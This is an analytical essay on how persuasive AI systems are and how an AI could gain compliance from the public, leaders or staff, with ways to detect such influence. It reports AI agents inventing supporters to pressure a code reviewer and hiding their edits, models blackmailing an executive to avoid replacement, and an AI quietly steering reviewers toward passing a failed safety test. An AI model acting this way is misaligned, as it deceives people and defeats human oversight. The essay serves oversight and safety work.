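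If persuasion depends on the number of claims, the returns diminish quickly. Tripling the number from 12 to 37 added about 4 points. At that rate, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims in total, or about eight a minute for 14 minutes. The pattern also fits the disappointing results of the coaching. The coached debaters made 54 per cent more claims, which should have added only about 1.6 points, too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

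An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it to rely on facts and evidence raised it by 27 per cent, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Building a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, and giving it personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

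The successful training method used a second model, trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this help, a small open model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. To improve in the same way, an AI would need records of which replies had changed people's minds, but ordinary chat logs don't contain ratings of people's views before and after the conversation.

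The weak effect of personal information is evidence against the fear that an AI could find a uniquely effective way to persuade each person. But the models had only a few facts about each person, such as age, party and a short explanation of their view. An AI companion that had talked to someone every evening for three years would know far more.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because telling another model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing helpful facts runs out of true ones.

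Listeners in the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied. This is some evidence against Mercier's view that people check what others tell them. They may do so when a claim conflicts with something they know, but few people know enough about housing policy to spot a wrong statistic.

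*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. However, its search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of the studies tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the AI couldn't answer objections with many new claims.

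In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models talk with people before real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models argued for one of the two leading candidates, and the conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but knowing this was not enough to protect them.

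### Pennies for charity

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people donated to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with a canvasser or an AI. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Each potential donor received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it.

People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI was more than three times as effective, but the difference was 15 pence. People were also giving away money that the researchers had just given them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that gifts of less than a pound are a good guide to real donations. The canvassers were also typing, and they may be better face to face.

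### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

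An AI that could talk to people repeatedly might make up for this. Suppose each conversation moves a person's opinion 10 points and 40 per cent of any change remains a month later, roughly as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. With one conversation a month, the person's opinion would eventually settle into a pattern, standing about 17 points from where it began after each conversation (10 ÷ (1 − 0.4)) and slipping back to about 7 before the next. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up this way, and later ones may achieve less because the person has already heard the best arguments.

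### The 2026 midterms

If AI can persuade as well as experiments suggest, its effects should also appear in ordinary life. Tadepalli looked for them in the 2026 US midterm elections and in covert influence operations, and found almost none. The figures behind this conclusion vary in quality.

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which credits the journalism institute Poynter. Tadepalli cites the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that by early September it had found only 164 such advertisements, costing just under $80 million. The group calls its total an undercount. It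 finds advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so it could easily miss the most convincing ones.

Tadepalli writes that Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending, while Deck reports that 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. By either measure, the party that used AI most lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that the Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists replied that campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

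Tadepalli's strongest argument is that if AI messages had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, a figure Tadepalli takes from The Washington Post. This makes a large late swing towards the Republicans unlikely. But the messages might have gained Republicans half a point while other events lost them five, and any voters the messages won over early would already have been counted in the polls.

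Advertisements also can't reply to the people who see them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same AI. Chatbots that text voters are therefore closer to the experiments than advertisements are. Several campaigns used them, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

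Few voters wrote back. Tadepalli cites CBS News for a campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters responded. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that sells AI texting, gave a higher range of 5 to 10 per cent. He said about 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied went on to exchange ten or more texts. Tadepalli gives the same percentages for voters who stayed with the chatbot for an hour or more, which would show much greater interest than ten short texts.

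Even on the most optimistic of these figures, very few people talk with the chatbot. If a campaign texts 100,000 people, 10 per cent reply and 20 per cent of those keep going, 2,000 people have a real conversation with it. If each moves by 14 points, as in the experiments, the average change among all 100,000 is less than 0.3 points. With a 1.7 per cent response rate, it is about 0.05 points or less. The chatbots could therefore have been as persuasive as in the experiments without visibly affecting the result.

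### Covert influence operations

Since 2024 OpenAI has reported on people who used its models to run secret influence campaigns from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a 1-to-6 rating of how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. According to Tadepalli, many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

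These operations used models from 2024, mostly to write posts. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that influence operations now use AI for two-way conversations. OpenAI's reports also cover only the operations it discovered, and an undiscovered campaign could have been more successful. Still, a campaign that changed millions of minds would be hard to miss, so the reports are reasonable evidence that AI had not yet given propagandists a large audience.

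Researchers in Zurich tested AI persuasion on an existing audience by secretly having GPT-4o comment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the accounts seem to have changed people's minds more often than about 98 per cent of human users did. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile.

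The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Ethics committees wouldn't normally allow such deception, so published experiments could understate how persuasive an AI that lies can be. But people on this forum had come to hear counterarguments, unlike most social media users.

### Influence on people who already trust the system

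None of the midterm evidence covers an AI that gains influence by advising an official instead of by swaying an election. The official might already rely on the AI and have no firm opinion on the subject, and there would be no rival campaign to argue the other side.

Election results also wouldn't reveal an AI's influence over a small group of officials. If an AI controlled how 500 officials voted in a country of 150 million voters, the result would change by about 0.0003 percentage points, though those officials might be able to do great damage through their jobs.

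The failure of AI messages to swing the midterms is only weak evidence that AI cannot steer people who trust it, because the messages would probably have failed either way. Suppose the chance of failure was 95 per cent if AI cannot steer such people and 90 per cent if it can. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it can should then lower that to about 49 per cent. But the midterms are strong evidence against the idea that today's AI could quickly build a mass movement among strangers, because a movement would also have to get strangers to listen.

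One experiment is closer to the case of a trusted adviser. For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary choices about money or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI assistant. The assistant tried to help some of them, but had a hidden aim of steering the others towards a harmful option.

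In the personal dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with a manipulative assistant, compared with 13 per cent with the helpful one. In the financial choices, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with a manipulative assistant, compared with either 28 or 36 per cent with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). Teaching the assistant established psychological tactics made hardly any difference. Most people called the manipulative assistants helpful, and at most 29 per cent of any group mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though the researchers didn't ask about this directly.

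These effects are much larger than in the eight-week experiment, perhaps because people had asked for advice and had no strong views to defend. The choices also weren't real, so people had nothing to lose. Someone spending their own savings might read the small print or phone a friend.

Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on people who have relied on the same assistant for years. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Familiarity could therefore make an AI more persuasive, but it would also help a colleague or spouse who disagreed with the AI.

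### Forethought's estimate

In early October 2026, about a month before the midterms, Forethought published an estimate of how persuasive AI was by then. Linch, who wrote it, defines persuasion very broadly. It includes deceiving people, building relationships, creating new ideologies and changing what a whole society regards as common knowledge. Linch then compares AI with four levels of human ability:

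1. The median person.
2. The median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale.
3. The best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person.
4. Clearly better than any human.

Linch's best guess is that AI lies between the first two levels. The experiments suggest a higher rating, and researchers may not yet have learned how to get the most from current models. But Linch sees few signs that AI persuasion has much effect in the world, and gives this more weight than the experiments, which Linch finds contrived.

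This seems sensible as an estimate of how much AI currently achieves, but less convincing as an estimate of its ability, because even a skilled persuader has no effect without access to an audience. Companies train their models not to manipulate users, campaigns have had little practice, and most voters ignore their texts. A misaligned AI inside a widely used assistant would face fewer of these obstacles. But nobody has shown that AI can do the slower work in Linch's definition, such as holding a coalition together or founding a religion that lasts.

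An AI could be dangerous without being as persuasive as Bill Clinton. An organisation with a million median professionals who never slept and all pursued the same aim would be unlike anything in history. But its size would help much less in winning over a single determined person, because a million people making the same pitch are not much more persuasive than one.

### From an opinion to a costly act

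In nearly all these experiments, people answered a question on a slider, chose an imaginary product or gave away a few pence within minutes of a conversation. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a scenario in which people would have to defend an AI against opponents for years and make some sacrifices to do so.

Changing people's opinions may not be the skill an AI would need to gain control. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no sign that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. An AI that had learned to change opinions might therefore have to learn separately how to get people to act. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI explain what a donation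 would achieve, because that approach had worked for political action.

The effect of persuasion also depends on how much people must risk or give up to act. Suppose willingness runs from 0 to 100, and people sign a petition if they are above 50 but risk their job only if they are above 95. Raising everyone's willingness by 14 points would add signatures from everyone who started between 36 and 50, but only those who started between 81 and 95 would become willing to risk their job, and there may be hardly any of them. The same persuasive skill could thus produce millions of signatures and almost no one who would risk their career.

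An AI that needed people to make sacrifices would do best to look for the few who were already close to making them, such as the users who feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot. Its task would be easier if the act it needed required little of people. An official who approves an extra week for an old model may give up nothing and soon forget it, which is much closer to giving away 21 pence than to joining a cult.

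## Whose compliance an AI would need

How persuasive an AI has to be depends on whose compliance it needs. It could seek the support of a large part of the public, the cooperation of a few leaders, or an ordinary employee's approval for a single step. Persuading an engineer to keep an old model running for another week is much easier than persuading a government to forbid anyone to switch it off, but it also gives the model far less.

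| Target | What they could give the AI | Conversion or compliance? | How long it must last | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large public | Votes, protests, and a high political price for shutting the AI down | A core of converts, compliance from the rest | Years | Political opponents, courts, journalists, supporters who change their minds |
| A few leaders | Laws, budgets, orders, exemptions from oversight | Compliance | Weeks or months, until others have carried out the orders | Subordinates, rivals, courts, voters, a company's board |
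| Ordinary staff | Access, a signature, a delay | Compliance, or just a mistake | Minutes or days | A second reviewer, a colleague, the employees themselves |

The public can give an AI very little directly. Even a million supporters wouldn't have access to a data centre, so they would have to put pressure on somebody who does, and maintain that pressure because each election could reverse the decision.

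A minister could put an AI in charge of a tax system and change the rules for removing it. The new rules would stay in force even if the minister stopped trusting the AI a week later. But rivals watch leaders closely, and leaders need other people to carry out their orders.

There are more ordinary staff than leaders, they attract less attention, and approving things may be a routine part of their job. But one approval has a limited effect. If a staff member approves an extra week, for example, the AI benefits only for that week unless it can use the time to gain something permanent, such as a copy of itself that its developer doesn't control.

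### Why seizing power has needed so many people

In March 1920, armed units occupied Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't release money to him, and a general strike brought the city to a halt. Kapp gave up after four days.

His failure illustrates the starting point of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which argues that power is spread across society because armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with an independent 97 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all 100 would do so is about 5 per cent. If AI did most of the work and the coup needed only ten people, the chance would be about 74 per cent. Real coups can survive a few refusals, and soldiers often do what the soldiers beside them do, but plotters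 still gain from needing fewer people.

Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to be much less effective if AI can replace the strikers. AI could then replace even the people who helped a ruler take power, leaving them with no leverage over the ruler. Forethought also warns of *secret loyalties*, in which AI systems appear to serve an institution but actually serve one person.

Forethought describes human plotters, but a misaligned AI could benefit from the same change. If AI systems did the work of Berlin's clerks and bankers, an AI that controlled those systems would need to influence only the few people who still gave the systems orders. The AI would gain much less if the systems came from several companies and didn't obey it. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

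No government has replaced most of its staff with AI, but work at AI companies is already changing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees could still refuse to approve an agent's work, but they had little time to check it.

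### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) examines whether experts who work with an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. Its experiment is the best evidence so far of how much an AI can influence skilled people at work.

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to assess whether an advisory programme made farms more productive, then recommend expanding or ending it.

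Each analyst faced four choices between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and whether to give large farms more weight than small ones. For each choice and for the final recommendation, the agent favoured an option picked by coin flip. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

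On the four choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, adds that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. But the agent had usually stated its view before the analyst took a position. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

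When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. Wright (2026) notes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six people guessed the study was about AI's influence, but none of them suspected a coin flip. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell how many analysts the agent persuaded and how many just went along with it, but either would be enough for an AI that needed only the decision.

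The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its support for an option made analysts 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it, which could be due to chance. However, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and 50 people is a small sample, so the true link may be weaker.

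If the link is real, an AI could steer a conclusion without arguing for it. An AI assistant helping a team decide whether a new model is safe to release could suggest which tests to include, how to treat unclear results and how serious a failure must be to count. Each suggestion might be reasonable, and a colleague who checked the work wouldn't find any errors, but together the suggestions could turn a fail into a pass.

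The 86 per cent figure doesn't measure how often experts would approve something harmful. Both options were always defensible, so the analysts had little reason to resist. They also had no special knowledge of farming, and no real farm depended on their advice. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts.

More experience might not have helped much. The Transmitter describes an older study of 50 professionals who read breast X-rays, in which the six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another study, a false asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents, unlike the students, mostly denied it.

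The analysts may also have had good reason to rely on the agent. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The coin flips didn't decide who used AI, so other differences between the two groups might explain part of this gap. But if AI use caused most of it, the gap supports a central premise of the trusted-adviser argument, that people who rely on AI do better work than people who don't. Heeding a warning to trust AI less would then make the analysts' work worse.

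### The July 2026 incident

The analysts had agreed to work with an AI, but in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents tried to influence people who had not agreed to take part.

AISI tested how well seven models could solve a computer security challenge inside a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action towards real people and organisations. It reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

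In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The code needed a volunteer's approval, so the agent invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged other people to try to get them to run harmful code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it thinks several cases came close to succeeding.

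The agent was trying to win over one person who could approve one step, which seems like the easiest kind of target. It invented supporters, a crude version of the united group in a Chinese prison cell, but this volunteer could ignore them and look at the code.

The incident is good evidence that an AI agent may try to deceive people without being told to, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's rate at nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. But some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the nine cases weren't all independent. The models also had their filters off, and ordinary users don't get them that way.

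The incident also doesn't show that the agent wanted power or tried to avoid being switched off. According to AISI, it acted to complete the task it had been set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs without this mistake. AISI's testers wanted the agent to solve the challenge and would have rejected only its methods, so the agent is a doubtful example of a misaligned AI if that means one with unintended goals.

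It is harder to settle whether the agent knew its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that its targets were not real therefore does not reliably explain why it attacked. Models from other companies gave similar results.

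The agent's motive made little difference to the volunteer. An agent trying only to finish its task may put the same pressure on a reviewer as one trying to escape human control. But an AI with a longer plan would have more reason to be patient, and might not have risked exposure for one test.

A leader's refusal may not stop an AI either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude took evidence of apparent wrongdoing to Anthropic's leaders, and a simulated Dario Amodei reviewed it and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge the decision and coached her on how to blow the whistle. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called this "clearly an example of AI out of control" because Claude had worked around a human decision, though many people would sympathise with Claude. The employee had her own reasons to act, so she wouldn't have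 needed to care about Claude's goals.

### Payment, threats and plain instructions

An AI may not need to change anyone's mind. It could pay people, threaten them, or tell them what to do in a setting where they normally follow instructions.

We can learn little about these methods from the evidence on cults. Barker counted people who gave up careers to join the Unification Church, but her figures leave out any printers, landlords and coach drivers who served it for ordinary pay and didn't have to believe in anything. Thought reform is a slightly better guide, since soldiers in the Korean camps cooperated for cigarettes and fresh fruit without becoming Communists. But their captors controlled nearly everything they had, which made small rewards valuable.

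**Payment** can secure serious and lasting cooperation. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 because he needed money. He continued until his arrest in 1994 and received about $2.5 million. An AI would first need money it could spend without anyone asking why. It would also have to keep paying, and a rival or an employer could offer more. Somebody who takes a bribe may keep the money and do nothing, and the AI would have little legal recourse.

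**Threats** require fewer resources, but they show the victim that the AI is hostile. In a 2025 simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an AI learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several leading models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The executive was fictional, so the result is some evidence about whether an AI would make threats, but not about whether a real person would give in. A real executive might confess to his wife, tell a colleague, or have the AI switched off.

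The risk for the AI in both cases is that somebody will report it before anyone agrees. If it approaches people one at a time and stops when somebody either agrees or reports it, then:

*chance of agreement before a report = share who agree ÷ (share who agree + share who report)*

Suppose 2 per cent of people would accept a bribe from an AI and 10 per cent would report it. The AI would have only a 17 per cent chance of finding someone who accepts before someone reports it. If it instead offered an ordinary-looking job that 30 per cent would accept and one in 1,000 would report, its chance would be more than 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an AI would do better to make a request look normal than to make it tempting or frightening.

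**Plain instructions** are the most ordinary kind of request. In an experiment published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown man telephoned 22 hospital nurses, said he was a doctor and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, but 21 of the nurses went to give the drug before the researchers stopped them. In a 1977 experiment by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, where the drug was familiar and nurses could talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

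Employees increasingly take instructions from software, and a technician who receives a work order to reconnect a machine has no reason to wonder whether an AI wrote it for its own purposes. If the technician complies, the AI has succeeded without having to persuade, pay or frighten them. The second experiment suggests that employees could avoid this if, like the nurses, they understand what they are handling and can ask someone about it.

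These methods are probably easier than conversion when the AI needs a single act. They work less well for anything that takes years, because people stop when the payments stop and may ask more questions as the instructions become stranger. They also work only if the people the AI can reach are able to give it what it needs.

### Three signatures and one adviser

Organisations often protect important decisions by requiring more than one approval. How well this works depends on whether the reviewers reach their judgments independently.

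Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of misleading any one reviewer. If three reviewers must all approve a step and each judges it independently, the AI has only a 0.8 per cent chance of misleading all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if all three follow the same AI's advice, they will make the same mistakes, and the chance can stay near 20 per cent, in which case requiring three approvals is barely safer than requiring one.

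Partial dependence also raises the probability a lot. If the reviewers follow the same adviser half the time and judge independently the other half, the probability is about 0.104 (half of 0.2 plus half of 0.008), which is 13 times as high as with full independence.

| Approval rule | Chance that the AI gets its approval |
|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% |
| Any one of three reviewers can approve alone | 49% |
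| All three must approve, and judge independently | 0.8% |
| All three must approve, but follow the same adviser half the time | 10% |
| All three must approve, and always follow the same adviser | 20% |

This makes the trusted-adviser argument harder to dismiss, because requiring extra signatures does little to protect a minister if everyone who signs used the same AI as the minister to read the file.

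Giving each reviewer a separate copy of the same AI wouldn't help much. KIberblick reports that when Herdagdelen and colleagues ran their agent without telling it which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Three analysts who each consulted a fresh copy would all receive those five options about 75 per cent of the time (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91). They would look like three experts who had reached the same conclusion independently, even though all three answers came from one model. Systems from rival suppliers would probably disagree more often.

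An organisation could also have one reviewer work without AI. But if unaided analysts make serious errors much more often, that reviewer would be more independent but less reliable, and colleagues might learn to ignore their objections. It would be easier to have all three reviewers write down their own view before they see the AI's. Herdagdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents ask for the user's opinion first, or give the best argument for each option.

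Requiring three approvals is also a mistake when the decision is to switch an AI off. The AI would then have to mislead only one of the three people to stay on, and would have a 49 per cent chance of doing so if they judged independently. A company that requires three signatures to give an AI more access should therefore let any one of the signatories withdraw it. This will cause some needless interruptions, and the company will have to resist abolishing the rule after the first few.

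## How such influence could be detected

Families often noticed a cult's influence before anyone else did. A son stopped calling, or a daughter left university to sell flowers for a man she believed was the Messiah. Former members later described what had happened to them, and anyone who wanted to investigate knew who the leader was. Whether an AI's influence would leave the same signs depends on whether the AI leads a movement or advises an official:

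| Warning sign | An AI that leads a movement | An AI that misleads an official |
|---|---|---|
| Broken family ties | Likely among the most devoted followers | Unlikely |
| Sudden change of life | Likely among the most devoted followers | Unlikely, since the official keeps the same job and habits |
| Defectors | Many, because members keep leaving | Few, because the official may never learn of the deception |
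| Visible leader | The AI, or whoever speaks for it | None, since the AI looks like ordinary office software |

A movement would be easy to find. Adele Lopez discovered spiralism by reading public posts, which its followers wanted people to read. An official who believes a false briefing is much harder to find, mainly because, unlike someone who has been bribed or threatened, they don't know there is anything to report.

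Companies usually store what their chatbots write, at least for a while. Cult leaders rarely left such records, and nobody recorded what cellmates said to a prisoner in Peking. Investigators can also put the same question to the same model a thousand times, which they could never do with a cult leader. They can look for signs of influence in the person, the conversation, the wider population and the model itself.

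### The person

People notice clumsy manipulation. When Smith and colleagues first tested a chatbot with a hidden objective on 12 volunteers, it pushed so openly that many noticed the manipulation without help. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment, in which people who saw no warning labels moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful objective, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw the labels. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, so feeling sure after a conversation doesn't show that the AI was honest.

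Even with the labels on screen, people rarely questioned the chatbot's motives. The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from the 238 people who had the labels. About 40 per cent carried on the conversation and 28 per cent disputed the content of the advice, but fewer than 5 per cent confronted the chatbot about its intentions. The labels also reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than their willingness to act on its advice.

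The labels depended on information that nobody would have about a real misaligned AI. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use and which hidden incentive to serve, and the interface turned this plan into labels. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and an AI classifier labelled replies too. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the two researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other. The classifier was nearly useless, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 with them. The researchers' own disagreement is just as worrying, because it suggests that the text of a reply often isn't enough to determine whether it is manipulative.

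The experiment therefore shows how much accurate labels would help, but not how to produce them. People may do better to look at their own situation than to hunt for tactics. The evidence on cults, dependency and gradual commitment suggests some questions that a person, or a colleague, could ask:

- Is the AI the only source for a belief that matters?
- Has the person stopped discussing the subject with anyone else, or started hiding the conversations?
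- Would they have agreed to the latest request if the AI had made it at the start?
- Can they give the best argument against what the AI recommends?
- Would the decision give an AI more access, more time or less supervision?

Nobody has tested whether these questions help. Many people who use a harmless assistant would give a worrying answer to at least one of them, and somebody already devoted to an AI may not want to ask them. The last question is probably the most useful for an organisation, because a colleague can answer it without knowing the person's state of mind.

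### The conversation

A company can examine far more conversations than any user will ever have. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person believes something false, makes a value judgment that isn't really their own, or acts against their own values. This is much milder than a lasting loss of control over AI.

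The researchers usually couldn't tell from a conversation what somebody's values were, so they mainly measured the *potential* for three kinds of harm:

1. **Distorted beliefs.** The AI might confirm a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them.
2. **Distorted value judgments.** A user might ask whether their partner is a bad person and accept the verdict.
3. **Distorted actions.** A user might send a break-up message that the AI wrote, word for word.

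They rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for four circumstances that might make harm more likely: the user treats the AI as an authority, is attached to it, depends on it, or is in a vulnerable state.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
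| Severe potential for distorted actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% (1 in 300) |

Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use.

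In most of these conversations, users asked for verdicts, scripts and confirmation without pressure from the AI, and usually accepted what they got. Conversations that distorted beliefs tended to escalate, much as in the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, while the other two kinds mostly stayed at the same level.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which a user had apparently adopted a distorted belief. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that users had made a value judgment that wasn't really their own or had acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Complaints can therefore reveal harm that people have recognised, but a company that waited for them would miss most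 of the people who still believed what the AI had told them.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise continued for months and could have several causes. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, for instance, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects.

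The study's method has two weaknesses as a way to catch a misaligned AI. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss an AI that asked for a little more every week for six months. They also used Claude models to judge Claude's conversations, and a misaligned model might not flag its own influence. People checked a sample of the classifier's ratings, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of their own. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" would count as matching "severe". A classifier from another company would be a better safeguard against a model that protects itself.

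Nothing in the results suggests that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. An AI with a hidden goal would push many users in the same direction, a pattern nobody could see from a single conversation.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of harmful conversations but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million conversations, the results would be:

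| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9 per cent, would be right. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 900 hours.

The problem is much worse for an AI that lies only when it matters. If one conversation in a million contained such a lie, the detector would probably catch it, but the reviewers would have to find it among about 10,000 false alarms. They could also read the lie and fail to recognise it, because after thousands of harmless conversations they would expect the next one to be harmless too.

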